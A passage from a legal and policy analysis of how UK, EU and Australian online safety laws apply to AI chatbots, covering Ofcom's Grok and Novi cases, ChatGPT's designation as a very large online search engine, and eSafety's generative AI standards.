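Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information the week after it opened the investigation. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" on 17 February, in which its researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices to test X and the version of Grok on X during February and March.

Later, in May, X gave Ofcom commitments on how it would handle illegal hate and terror content. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* that these had no bearing on the Grok case. Ofcom (2026) covered both the commitments and the Grok case in an update of 14 October. It announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it responds to user reports of suspected hate and terror content.

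Ofcom narrowed its Grok case to concentrate on illegal content. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that a fault in X's protections for children had, in certain circumstances, let users who had not proved they were adults open pornography behind an age gate. The fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, and X fixed it at once. Ofcom then stopped pursuing X's duties to protect children, without deciding whether X had broken them.

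This choice makes the status of the Grok account's posts more important. The case also could not test section 81, the Act's rule on privately generated pornography, because Ofcom did not list it among the provisions at issue.

By the October update, nine months into the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. It planned another update before the end of 2026. If it provisionally finds against X, it must let the company respond before making a final decision. X changed its product within days, but Ofcom had still not said whether the law required those changes, so other companies planning an image tool had little to guide them. People who want to rely on existing powers can argue that X acted quickly and that Ofcom must follow a fair process if its decision is to survive a challenge.

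Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs on 20 October that when Ofcom reaches the limits of the Act, it will look for other things it can do, which could include asking the government for more powers (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

### Pornography cases

Ofcom has already enforced the section 81 duty to use age checks, the one duty that clearly covers images only their maker can see. Itai Tech ran Undress.cc, a "nudification" site where users could upload a photograph and have AI appear to remove the person's clothes. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that the case began on 9 May 2025 because the site did not seem to have the required checks. In June, Ofcom sent the company a formal request for information, which the company answered only after Ofcom issued a provisional decision on 17 September.

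On 20 November Ofcom (2025) fined Itai Tech £50,000 for not having age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer. When setting the larger fine, Ofcom took into account that the company had blocked visitors with British internet addresses soon after the investigation opened. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that Itai Tech had applied for removal from the UK companies register. The company still paid, and Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026.

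Ofcom therefore quickly got a practical result from powers it already had, since the site became unavailable to most people in Britain long before the fine. But Itai Tech's breach was that children could see the images, not that it made naked pictures of women without their consent.

xAI might benefit from the same limit. In February Ofcom was examining whether to investigate xAI's compliance with the rule on age checks, and was still demanding answers from the company about the risks of its service. Its October account of the X case does not mention xAI. Even if Ofcom investigated and won, the man in the earlier example could prove his age and undress his colleague's photograph as before.

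Ofcom's investigation of Novi, opened on 15 January 2026, may matter more for private conversations. Novi runs Joi.com, where people talk to AI companions. According to Ofcom (2026), the site had almost 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in Britain. Ofcom suspected that the site lacked highly effective age checks. The case was still open in June 2026.

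Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) relies on sections 12 and 36, not section 81, which covers a provider's own pornography. Section 36 deals with assessing whether children are likely to use a service, and Ofcom suspected that Novi had not carried out this assessment or kept a written record. Section 12 requires user-to-user services to protect children from harmful content that counts as user-generated, so Ofcom appears to think that at least some pornographic content on Joi.com comes from users.

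Ofcom has not published its reasoning. It may be relying on the position in its 2024 letter about chatbots that users make for each other. Rei-Anderson considers that position questionable. The Act requires that another user may encounter the content, so a conversation between one person and a chatbot would probably not qualify.

The disagreement is over who generates the chatbot's reply. If the person who built the character generates it, the person chatting is "another user" and the Act applies. The Act does not apply if the person chatting generates the reply by writing the prompts, because nobody else sees it. Section 55 does not settle this, because both people have used the tool.

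A decision against Novi could therefore be the first to treat a private chatbot conversation as regulated content under the general safety duties. That would strengthen the case for using existing powers fully, at least for sites where users create characters for each other. But Ofcom might avoid the issue if Joi.com has a simpler sharing function, such as a gallery where users can see each other's pictures.

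### The European Commission's investigation

The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators a way to examine a chatbot without deciding whose content its replies are. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. As a very large online platform, X must look for "systemic risks", meaning serious dangers its service may create for society. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists three that the Commission will examine: the spread of illegal content, negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

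Only the first of these depends on content spreading. If thousands of users suffered serious harm from private conversations with Grok inside X, the Commission could ask whether X had foreseen the danger, even if every reply was legal and seen only by the user who received it. Ofcom has no equivalent power over lawful but harmful answers from a social network's own chatbot. But the European duty concerns large-scale risks, so it gives the Commission little reason to act on a single conversation, however harmful.

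X should also have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding any Grok function likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks. According to DW, a senior Commission official told reporters there were grounds to believe X had not done so. The official added that the January changes did not resolve all the problems.

Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had no right to leave Grok out, because Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the Digital Services Act also requires a platform to assess. Because the law relies on self-assessment, a company can avoid an awkward finding by deciding that a product is outside its report.

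The duty applies to the model's design only indirectly. The Digital Services Act covers risks from the design and functioning of a platform's algorithmic systems, and its list of possible remedies includes testing and adapting them. The Commission can therefore ask whether X tested Grok's image editor before launch and whether its safeguards were adequate. If they were not, it could require X to reduce the risk. Retraining the model or changing its filters might be the most effective way to do that, but X could also comply by restricting the editor to fewer people or removing it. The Commission could not use this duty to tell xAI how to train a model that X does not use.

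It is also unclear how far the duty covers Grok outside X. Vergnolle identifies three variants of Grok, and a broad reading of "related system" might include the standalone app. The Commission has described its case more narrowly, as one about deploying "Grok's functionalities" into X. On that description, the standalone service falls outside the investigation, much as it fell outside Ofcom's.

Some of the failures that Vergnolle describes happened before anything appeared on X. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A lawsuit also accuses xAI of training the model on child sexual abuse material, though no court had ruled on that allegation when Vergnolle wrote. People who want a separate law for developers can fairly argue that a regulator should be able to examine decisions about staffing and training directly, whether or not the developer's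 group also owns a social network.

The Commission's case was still pending on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. That week an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect under the AI Act. Vergnolle asks whether vigorously enforcing the existing rules would be better than adding new ones. She has a good point about Grok's posts on X, because the Digital Services Act already required X to assess the danger. But the systemic risk duty does not apply to a standalone nudification site with too few users to qualify as a very large platform, so enforcing that duty more vigorously would not affect such a site.

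## Whether searching the web makes a chatbot a search engine

The Commission could investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act because X had built it into a very large social network. ChatGPT is not part of a social network, but it can search the web, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service to receive such a designation. EU legislators adopted the category in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

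Search engine providers must publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, and those with at least 45 million can face the heaviest duties. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. It reported 159.1 million in April 2026, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. All these figures count only people who used the search features.

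ChatGPT was therefore far above the threshold from the start, and legal questions caused the delay. Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament in February that the Commission aimed to finish by the end of March, as Stieffatre reported in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, but it took five months longer. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission, and OpenAI in its own transparency reports, had already applied the general rules for search engines to ChatGPT since 2024. The August decision moved it into the top tier.

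The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) gives the end of December as the start of the new duties. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". The dates are consistent if the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, because the four months would then end on 31 December.

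### The definition in Article 3(j)

Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries on any subject to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in a particular language. The query can be a keyword, a voice request, a phrase "or other input". The service must return results "in any format" in which users can find information related to what they asked for.

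A chatbot that searches the web easily meets the part of the definition about queries. A typed question is a phrase, a spoken question is a voice request, and ChatGPT accepts questions on any subject.

The next part of the definition requires a search of all websites "in principle". In *Between search and platform* (2026), Lorente and Gardhouse of The Future Society, a think tank, explain that ChatGPT search relies on outside search providers and on material from OpenAI's partners, and that publishers can keep their sites out of its results. They do not think these gaps matter, because no search engine covers everything. Even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. The requirement still excludes some products, such as a bank's chatbot that searches only the bank's own help pages.

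Legislators allowed results "in any format" rather than requiring a list of links. If ChatGPT reads six pages about a new tax rule and writes a paragraph with links to them, the user has received information related to the question.

That leaves the requirement that a search engine be an intermediary service, which is where most of the legal dispute lies.

### The case for looking at what the service does

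Supporters of the designation say the law should classify a service by its function. Six months before the decision, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that leaving ChatGPT out would put form above function. It noted that the Commission had already taken a "functional approach" to the word "provider" when it fined X €120 million in December 2025.

EU legislators had also considered chatbots by 2024, when they adopted the AI Act. A passage from that Act's preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 119*, says that the Digital Services Act "should be interpreted in a technology-neutral manner". Its example is an online chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to the information it already has and produces a single answer. That is a fair description of ChatGPT search. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not create duties,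 and this one is in the AI Act, not the Digital Services Act. It is still good evidence of how legislators expected the definition to work.

People also use ChatGPT as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches the web for 46 per cent of queries, and users can make it their browser's default search tool. Older search engines such as Google and Bing have become more like chatbots and now write summaries with AI. Lorente and Gardhouse also cite research in which Google users who saw a summary were about half as likely to click through to another website.

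This convergence is the best argument for the Commission's reading. If a service stopped being a search engine once a model wrote the answer, Google could avoid the rules by removing its links and keeping its summaries. People would still ask it the same questions but have less chance to check the sources.

### The case that ChatGPT is an author

The Digital Services Act recognises three kinds of intermediary. A "mere conduit" carries data, a caching service stores it briefly to speed up delivery, and a hosting service stores information that users provide and ask it to store. Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, told Tech Policy Press before the designation that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of them.

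In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, gives a deeper reason for doubt. The law is based on the assumption that an intermediary stays essentially neutral towards material that other people have produced, and so has no editorial responsibility for it. A list of links fits this assumption fairly well, but ChatGPT selects facts, chooses between conflicting sources and writes the sentences. Bassini suggests that compiling other people's content becomes editorial work at some point.

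Critics can also point to the Act's rule for counting users. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a search engine's active user is someone who has entered a query and seen information "indexed and presented" on its interface. An index is an organised store of web pages that a search engine builds in advance. Legislators evidently had such a system in mind, although ChatGPT search also uses indexes, including those of its outside search providers.

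Lorente and Gardhouse answer the first objection by classing search engines as hosting services. They argue that users provide their queries and implicitly ask the service to store them. ChatGPT likewise keeps prompts so that people can return to earlier conversations. But this is a reason to treat ChatGPT as a host only of its users' prompts, and regulators are worried about its answers. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the answers themselves do not meet the hosting test.

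The Digital Services Act uses the idea of an "intermediary" for two purposes that should be kept separate. It protects some intermediaries from liability for other people's content, and neutrality matters a great deal for that protection. It also requires large services to assess the risks they create. A company could lose the protection for sentences its own model wrote and still have to assess the risks of its search engine. If OpenAI is the author of ChatGPT's answers, it has more control over them than Google has over the websites it lists, so authorship is a poor reason to give OpenAI fewer duties.

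Liability may have influenced the choice of category. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that by calling ChatGPT a platform, the Commission would have implied that the model's words were third-party material that OpenAI merely stored. OpenAI could then have claimed the legal protection that social networks have for their users' posts. Designating ChatGPT as a search engine avoided that implication, though courts may still have to decide who is responsible for a false or defamatory answer.

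On balance, the Commission has the stronger case when ChatGPT searches the web. The definition of a search engine in Article 3(j) leaves the format of results open, and the neutrality objection would apply to Google's AI summaries too. No court had applied the definition to generative AI as of February, according to Verfassungsblog, so a court could still disagree.

### Whether the designation covers all of ChatGPT

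The Commission's designation appears to cover ChatGPT as a whole, although OpenAI's figures are for ChatGPT search. The designation names "ChatGPT", and a Commission statement that Pinsent Masons quotes describes it as an AI system that can respond to prompts, "including by searching the web", and therefore as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

The decision does not necessarily mean that every duty applies to every conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had proposed ways of designating ChatGPT three years earlier, say the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking side but not for its private messages, though both are in the same app. If ChatGPT were treated the same way, ordinary conversations with it could fall outside the strictest rules.

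According to The Next Web, Politico's reporters similarly described the designation as too narrow to cover most of the chatbot's conversations. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Digital Services Act, called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine". She feared that the Act's strongest obligations would not cover emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design, and asked the Commission for clarification.

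The main argument for wider coverage is that Article 34 also requires providers to assess "related systems", a duty that came up over Grok too. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system. The Commission's notice also points towards wider coverage, because the risks it says OpenAI must assess include negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being. A chatbot is more likely to cause such harm in a long personal conversation than when it looks up a train timetable.

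The Snapchat comparison is weaker than it looks. Snapchat's private messages come from its users, and the company can run its public features without private messaging. In ChatGPT, the same model usually writes the answers with and without a search, in the same window and often in the same conversation, so it would be hard to assess one kind of answer without learning a good deal about the other.

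The Commission has designated ChatGPT by name, and ChatGPT's search function is clearly subject to the new duties, but it remains unclear how conversations without a search will be treated. The full decision could settle much of this, but the Commission had not yet published it in early September, when experts told Politico that they could not say precisely what OpenAI had to do.

### The same question with and without a search

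Suppose a woman in Lyon asks ChatGPT who is standing in her local election and which candidates oppose a new tram line. ChatGPT searches the web, finds the official list and two newspaper articles, and writes a short answer with links. She entered a query, the service searched the web, and she received related information, so the exchange meets the definition of a search engine. If ChatGPT often relies on fake news sites for such answers, OpenAI must treat that as a possible risk to elections.

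Now suppose ChatGPT answers the same question from its training alone. It names the candidates from the previous election and gives their old views on the tram. It has not searched any websites or shown the user anything from an index. On a literal reading of Article 3(j), she has not used a search engine, even though this answer is more likely to mislead her than one based on a web search.

Lorente and Gardhouse would include both answers drawn from a web search and answers drawn from the model's training. They argue that a model trained on much of the internet stores knowledge rather like an index does, and that both methods meet the same need for information. This takes the functional reading too far. Article 3(j) requires a search of websites, and an encyclopaedia also answers questions on many subjects without being a search engine. The recital on chatbots gives their argument little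 support, because it applies "to the extent that" the chatbot performs searches.

The Commission has a simpler way to bring the second answer within the duties. ChatGPT usually decides automatically whether a question needs a search. If it answers a question about a current election from old training data, the failure to search is arguably a fault in the search function. The Commission could ask OpenAI how ChatGPT makes that decision and how often the decision is wrong, without claiming that every reply is a search result.

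A conversation may also move from one kind of answer to the other. The Next Web suggests that a request to name the candidates should fall under the Act, while a discussion of whom to vote for may not. But if the woman in Lyon asks for advice after receiving the list, ChatGPT may base its reply on the articles it has just found, and OpenAI would then struggle to say where the search ended.

The Commission does not have to classify each message to enforce the risk duties, which concern patterns across a service with millions of users, such as a tendency to give outdated information before elections. The distinction between messages that involve a search and those that don't would matter more if the Commission or an auditor asked for records of conversations, because OpenAI could object to handing over those in which ChatGPT had not searched.

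### What the duties could mean for the underlying model

Like X, OpenAI must assess systemic risks every year and before introducing any critical new function. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be more demanding for AI companies than for older online services, because their products change so often and there is little guidance. A new model may change how ChatGPT answers almost every question while the app looks the same. If a new model does not count as a new function, OpenAI could make its most important changes without assessing their risks until the next annual assessment.

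A serious assessment would have to examine the model as well as the web pages it finds. To learn whether ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, for instance, OpenAI would need to test how the model summarises a poor source, whether it detects disagreement between good sources, and what it adds from its training. Vermeulen and Lemoine think Article 34 lets the Commission examine the model's design more broadly, "from training data to output ranking".

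Once OpenAI has found a risk, it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it. It might favour better sources, or make ChatGPT search whenever someone asks about an election. As with X and Grok, the measures need not include retraining the model. Bassini suggests that the Commission could require emergency mechanisms for users whose well-being is at immediate risk.

Independent auditors must then check OpenAI's compliance each year. They will need more than OpenAI's own account of its tests, because a model can behave well on the questions its developer chose and badly on others. They could ask ChatGPT their own questions, compare its answers with the pages it cites, and ask to see the results of tests OpenAI ran before releasing a new model.

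Outside researchers vetted by the authorities also gain the right, under Article 40(4), to request data to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's measures are adequate. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries narrow the range of news people see by taking visits away from news sites. Researchers could ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT searches the web, which publishers it cites and how many users follow the links.

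Unvetted researchers can obtain only data that is publicly accessible on the service. Such data is valuable on a social network, where millions of posts are public, but most ChatGPT conversations are private. Vetted researchers may therefore matter more for ChatGPT than for X or Reddit, and they will have to find ways to study conversations without exposing users' private information.

Two further duties could affect how OpenAI makes money. It recently began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries, and it will have to publish a searchable record of them. The Act also requires designated services to offer at least one recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like or do. Bassini says it is unclear when a chatbot's answer counts as a recommendation under the Act. If a personalised answer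 about which phone to buy counts, OpenAI may have to let users turn the personalisation off.

### How designation affects duties under the AI Act

OpenAI also has duties under the AI Act as the developer of the models behind ChatGPT. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118*, part of the Act's preamble, a model embedded in a designated platform or search engine is "subject to the risk-management framework" of the Digital Services Act. The company's corresponding duties under the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

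Designation could therefore spare OpenAI some duplicate work. If it has properly assessed ChatGPT's effects on elections under one law, it can argue that it should not have to do so again under the other. That is sensible where the two laws deal with the same danger. It also gives the Commission a reason to be strict about the first assessment, since a weak one might be used to satisfy both laws.

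The presumption appears only in a recital, and it no longer applies when a model creates serious risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover, such as the theft of ChatGPT's model weights or an agent escaping from a closed test. OpenAI also supplies its models to other companies, and an assessment of ChatGPT provides little information about how those companies use them.

The opposite problem is a danger that neither law deals with properly. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Politico that guidance under the AI Act was "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights", as The Next Web reports. A teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot may receive little attention under that law, and may receive little under the Digital Services Act either if the designation covers only web searches. The Commission can avoid this gap by treating ordinary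 conversations as part of ChatGPT's related systems. Leufer sees the designation as a chance to examine the product's design. The Commission has already used the Digital Services Act against Meta over design that it considers addictive for children.

### How Ofcom's position compares

Ofcom also treats live web search as a reason to regulate a chatbot. The standalone Grok service's images fell outside the illegal content duties partly because the service lacked it. The British and European definitions share a starting point, but their differences could lead to different results for the same product.

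| | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the service must search | In principle, all websites | More than one website or database |
| Must the provider control the search engine? | The definition does not require it | Yes |
| Minimum size | 45 million monthly EU users for the heaviest duties | None, but the service needs links with the UK |
| What the main duties concern | Systemic risks from the service and its related systems | Illegal content in results, and content harmful to children |
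| An answer written without a search | Possibly relevant to the risk assessment | Probably outside the search duties |

The British definition covers some products that the European one leaves out. A medical chatbot that searches five databases of journal articles could be a search service in Britain, but it would not meet the European definition in Article 3(j) because it does not search "all websites". It could also be far too small for an EU designation.

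ChatGPT may be easier to classify as a search engine in the EU than in Britain. In Britain, OpenAI could argue that somebody else controls the search engine, because ChatGPT uses outside search providers. Ofcom could reply that OpenAI runs its own web crawlers and decides when to search and what to do with the results. The Commission can avoid this argument, since the test in Article 3(j) is only whether the service allows users to search.

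Ofcom and the Commission differ more in what they can oversee once a chatbot has been classified. Ofcom's search duties cover the content that a search produces, so they depend on whether each answer came from a search. The Commission can ask about systemic risks from images that ChatGPT makes without a search, provided the Commission treats the image tool as part of the designated service or a related system. But this does little to help the victim of a particular image.

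### Whether a provider could escape by switching search off

If a chatbot falls under these laws because it searches the web, a company could avoid them by removing web search. In Britain this might work quickly, at least until the regulations planned under section 216A stop companies from avoiding the rules on illegal content this way.

In the EU it would take longer, because under Article 33 of the Digital Services Act the Commission ends a designation when a service has stayed below 45 million monthly users for a whole year. On its latest figures, OpenAI would have to lose more than three quarters of its search users to fall below that threshold. It could do so by switching search off, but ChatGPT would then have no information about events after its training and could not link to current sources.

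The savings would have to be very large to justify this. Verfassungsblog cites estimates that compliance costs one large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year, which is substantial but small compared with the damage to a product that people use for current information. The search engine label also has advantages. According to Search Engine Journal, a Commission decision of July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act lets chatbots with search functions qualify for access to Google's search data if they meet that law's definition of a search engine.

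A company might do better to keep search in its main assistant and launch a companion app without it, aimed at people who want someone to talk to. The companion app would not qualify as a search engine, even if it had 100 million users and posed the greater risk to their mental health. A smaller provider near the threshold could make search an optional extra, so that fewer people counted as search users.

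Other parts of ChatGPT could keep it within the Digital Services Act even without search. Paying users can build their own versions of the chatbot, called custom GPTs, and publish them for others to find. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this makes ChatGPT an online platform as well. Whether it falls into the Act's top tier would then depend on how many people use custom GPTs, and OpenAI has not published that number.

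### Gemini, Claude and a possible court challenge

The Commission's reasoning would apply to any popular assistant that searches the web. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude can do so, but ChatGPT was the only chatbot among the 28 services the Commission had designated by 31 August. Virkkunen said the Commission "will not hesitate" to designate any platform that meets the threshold. In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the law firm Burges Salmon advises companies with similar products to begin assessing the risks before the Commission designates them.

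In the meantime, the rules can apply unevenly to Google's AI answers. Google's search engine has been designated since 2023, so its AI summaries are already part of a service with the heaviest duties. The separate Gemini app has no designation of its own, even if it uses the same model to answer the same question.

Establishing user numbers may be the main obstacle to further designations. OpenAI published a figure for ChatGPT search that the Commission could act on, but a company that does not regard its chatbot as a search engine has little reason to publish one. The Commission can demand the figure or rely on other information, but it may then have to argue about both classification and user numbers.

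The Commission may also treat chatbots differently when they are part of another service. A Commission source told Stieffatre that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it could direct users to websites, but that the conclusion would have been different if it had been built into a social network, as Grok was into X.

OpenAI said after its designation that it was preparing to comply, and by early December it had not publicly announced a court challenge. Companies normally have two months and ten days from notification to ask the General Court to annul such a decision, so OpenAI's time had probably run out by mid-November. In 2025 the General Court dismissed challenges by Amazon and Zalando to their designations as very large platforms, but neither case concerned a chatbot. The first judgment on whether a model's written answer can be a search result may therefore come in a case brought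 by another AI company, if the Commission designates one that is less willing to accept designation.

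## Whether content law can place duties on the model's developer

OpenAI's duties under the Digital Services Act come from running ChatGPT, not from training the models behind it. If it had only sold its models to other firms, the Commission would have had no search engine to designate. Australia has gone furthest towards applying content law to companies that only supply models. Its binding rules, in force since December 2024, cover AI services, sites that distribute models and, to a small extent, developers that supply models to other businesses. The eSafety Commissioner made these rules under an Act passed in 2021, before chatbots were in common use.

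### How Australia wrote AI rules under a content law

The Australian Act gives industry the first chance to write its own rules. The eSafety Commissioner can ask trade associations to draft a code for their section of the online industry. If the draft does not protect the community well enough, the Commissioner can refuse to register it and instead make a binding "industry standard" under section 145.

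The eSafety Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) describes how this happened. In April 2022 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked eight sections of the industry for codes on the most harmful material. She registered six and, on 31 May 2023, refused the other two, which covered messaging services and "designated internet services", the Act's residual category. After a public consultation, she made her own standard for designated internet services in June 2024, and it took effect on 22 December. This took 32 months from her first request, so using an existing power did not make regulation quick.

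She could include AI because of the residual category. Section 14 of the Act covers any service that lets people access material over the internet, or delivers it to them that way, unless it is a social media, messaging or on-demand service. Under the definition quoted by Dundas Lawyers, "material" can be text, data, sound, images or anything else. A chatbot qualifies because it delivers text over the internet, even if it doesn't search the web and only the person using it sees the reply.

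Britain's Online Safety Act has a closed list of services, and Ofcom cannot add the chatbots that the list leaves out. In Australia, chatbots were already in a category for which the Commissioner could write rules, so she did not need to add them.

This category is so broad that it also includes the websites of newspapers, shops and hospitals. Much of the standard therefore deals with sorting services by risk and exempting the harmless ones from most duties.

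### Which AI services count as high impact

The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) concerns material that Australia's classification system would refuse to classify and that nobody may legally sell or import. Class 1A covers child sexual exploitation material, material that promotes terrorism, and extreme crime and violence material. Class 1B covers other crime and violence material, including instructions for crime, and material about drugs.

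A "high impact generative AI" service uses machine learning models to let people produce material, which could include material in the Refused Classification or X18+ category. X18+ is the rating for films of real sex between consenting adults. The definition excludes a service whose controls make the risk of generating material in either category "immaterial".

This exclusion gives companies a reason to build safeguards, because good enough safeguards take them out of the category. But the exclusion is narrow. The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) explains that a risk is immaterial if its consequences are insignificant or its likelihood is very low. Since the consequences of this material are almost always significant, the likelihood has to be very low for the risk to count as immaterial. The guidance adds that even general-purpose services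 that ban such material usually carry some risk that people will get around their safeguards.

A company that falls outside the category must still assess the risk that people in Australia will use its service to generate class 1A or 1B material. The result determines which of three tiers the service falls into, and the top two carry further duties. A chatbot inside a social network may be covered by the code for social networks instead, because the standard does not apply to a service if a code better matches its main purpose.

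High-impact services have the most demanding AI duties. Under section 22, the provider must:

- prevent its AI features from producing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material;
- regularly test its models for the risk that people will use them to produce such material, then promptly adjust the models or add safeguards;
- make the model's output distinguishable from other material, for example by embedding a mark of its origin;
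- warn people in Australia who look for child abuse images, and show links to reporting or support services alongside material generated from terms associated with child exploitation;
- automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs, and act on it.

Several of these duties concern the model as well as its output. A company such as OpenAI, which trains a model and runs its own chatbot on it, would have to test the model and check its training data if the chatbot counted as high impact.

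### Duties for platforms and model suppliers

The standard creates a separate category for "model distribution platforms", websites that make models available and let users upload them. The best known is Hugging Face. Developers that supply trained models for other organisations to build into their products are in a third category, "enterprise" services.

| Duty | High-impact AI service | Model distribution platform | Developer supplying models to businesses |
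|---|---|---|---|
| Ban class 1A and 1B material in the terms of use | Yes | Yes, with extra terms for uploaded models | No |
| Remove child exploitation and pro-terror material once aware of it, and close repeat offenders' accounts | Yes | Yes, and act on any model used to make it | No |
| Report serious threats to the police, and newly found material to expert bodies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detect and remove child abuse and pro-terror material that experts have already verified | Yes, where practicable | No | No |
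| Disrupt and deter attempts to make or share child exploitation and pro-terror material | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test and adjust models | Yes | No | No |
| Have enough skilled safety staff, and review safety features before a material change | Yes | No | No |
| Provide reporting tools and investigate complaints | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tell users about eSafety, and refer unresolved complaints about compliance to it | Yes | No | No |
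| Invest in better safety technology | With at least 1 million monthly users in Australia | No | No |
| Report on compliance when eSafety asks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notify eSafety of changes that significantly raise the risk of high-impact output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep records, and hand over risk documents when asked | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is nearly empty by eSafety's choice. Its consultation draft would have required enterprise services to set terms of use, disrupt and deter the worst material, and report on compliance. The eSafety Commissioner's *Fact sheet* (2024) on the post-consultation changes explains that these measures were out of proportion to the risk. It adds that eSafety was limiting model developers' duties while the market developed and the government considered "broader regulation". A companion *Fact sheet* (2024) identifies this regulation as mandatory AI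 guardrails that the industry department was working on.

This history is good evidence that content law can apply to developers, since eSafety drafted such duties and dropped them for policy reasons. It also suggests a content regulator may hesitate to use this power. eSafety expected another part of government to write the main rules for developers, much as supporters of a separate regime would want.

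### An API, a download and a laboratory

Suppose an Australian greetings card company builds a picture tool on a large developer's model, accessed through an API. If the tool lacks good safeguards, it is a high-impact service, and the company must test the model, adjust it and check the training data. The company probably cannot do any of these. A note to section 22 says that providers without the visibility or control to deploy every safeguard must rely on whatever else is available, such as filters on prompts and pictures. The developer could take all three steps but has no duty to do so for the API.

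The developer has some duties over the API. If it decides to relax the API's filters in a way that makes explicit or illegal output significantly more likely, it must notify eSafety as soon as practicable after the decision. Section 7 also requires any provider to carry out a risk assessment before making a material change to its service, unless the change will not increase the risk of class 1A or 1B material. Replacing the model behind an API with one that refuses fewer requests could well be a material change. If so, the developer would have to assess the new model before supplying it to Australian users, although eSafety's fact sheet does not include this in its short list of duties for low-risk services.

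With a downloadable model, most of the duties fall on the platform. Its terms of use must require whoever uploads a model to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use it to generate child exploitation or pro-terror material. If the platform learns that someone has used a model for this, it must take appropriate action, which can include limiting access to the model. The wording appears to cover use on a person's own computer after download, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

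A developer can avoid the platform's terms by publishing the weights on its own website. A model distribution platform must, by definition, let users upload models, so a site with only the developer's own models does not qualify. The site would still be a designated internet service, since a file of weights is data. But the required risk assessment concerns material that people generate using the service, and the site does not generate anything. The developer could reasonably argue that images made later on someone else's computer do not count, and rate its site as low risk.

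A developer with no consumer product is in the enterprise category if it sells to businesses with users in Australia. If it only uses its model internally, the standard will rarely matter. The Act exempts a service when nobody in Australia can access any of its material, so the Act does not cover a test inside a Californian laboratory. An internal tool used by staff in Sydney might technically be an enterprise service, with the same few duties.

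### AI companions and age-restricted material

The 2024 standard mostly concerns material that is illegal for everyone. A later group of industry codes protects children from material that adults may lawfully see. The eSafety Commissioner's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) applies to AI services that can generate pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, very violent material or instructions for violence. It expressly includes AI companion chatbots with any of these capabilities. Like the standard, it excludes services whose controls make the risk immaterial.

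The provider must rate the risk that Australian children will generate each kind of material. A service built mainly to produce one kind automatically gets the highest risk rating for it. High-risk services must check users' ages, and asking users to state their own age is not enough. Separate codes apply similar rules to companion features (those designed to simulate personal relationships through conversation) inside social networks and messaging services.

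These codes apply to written material, so they can require age checks for the erotic text conversations that Part 5 of the UK Act excludes. They also cover self-harm material even when it is not criminal, while regulations under section 216A generally could not cover such material.

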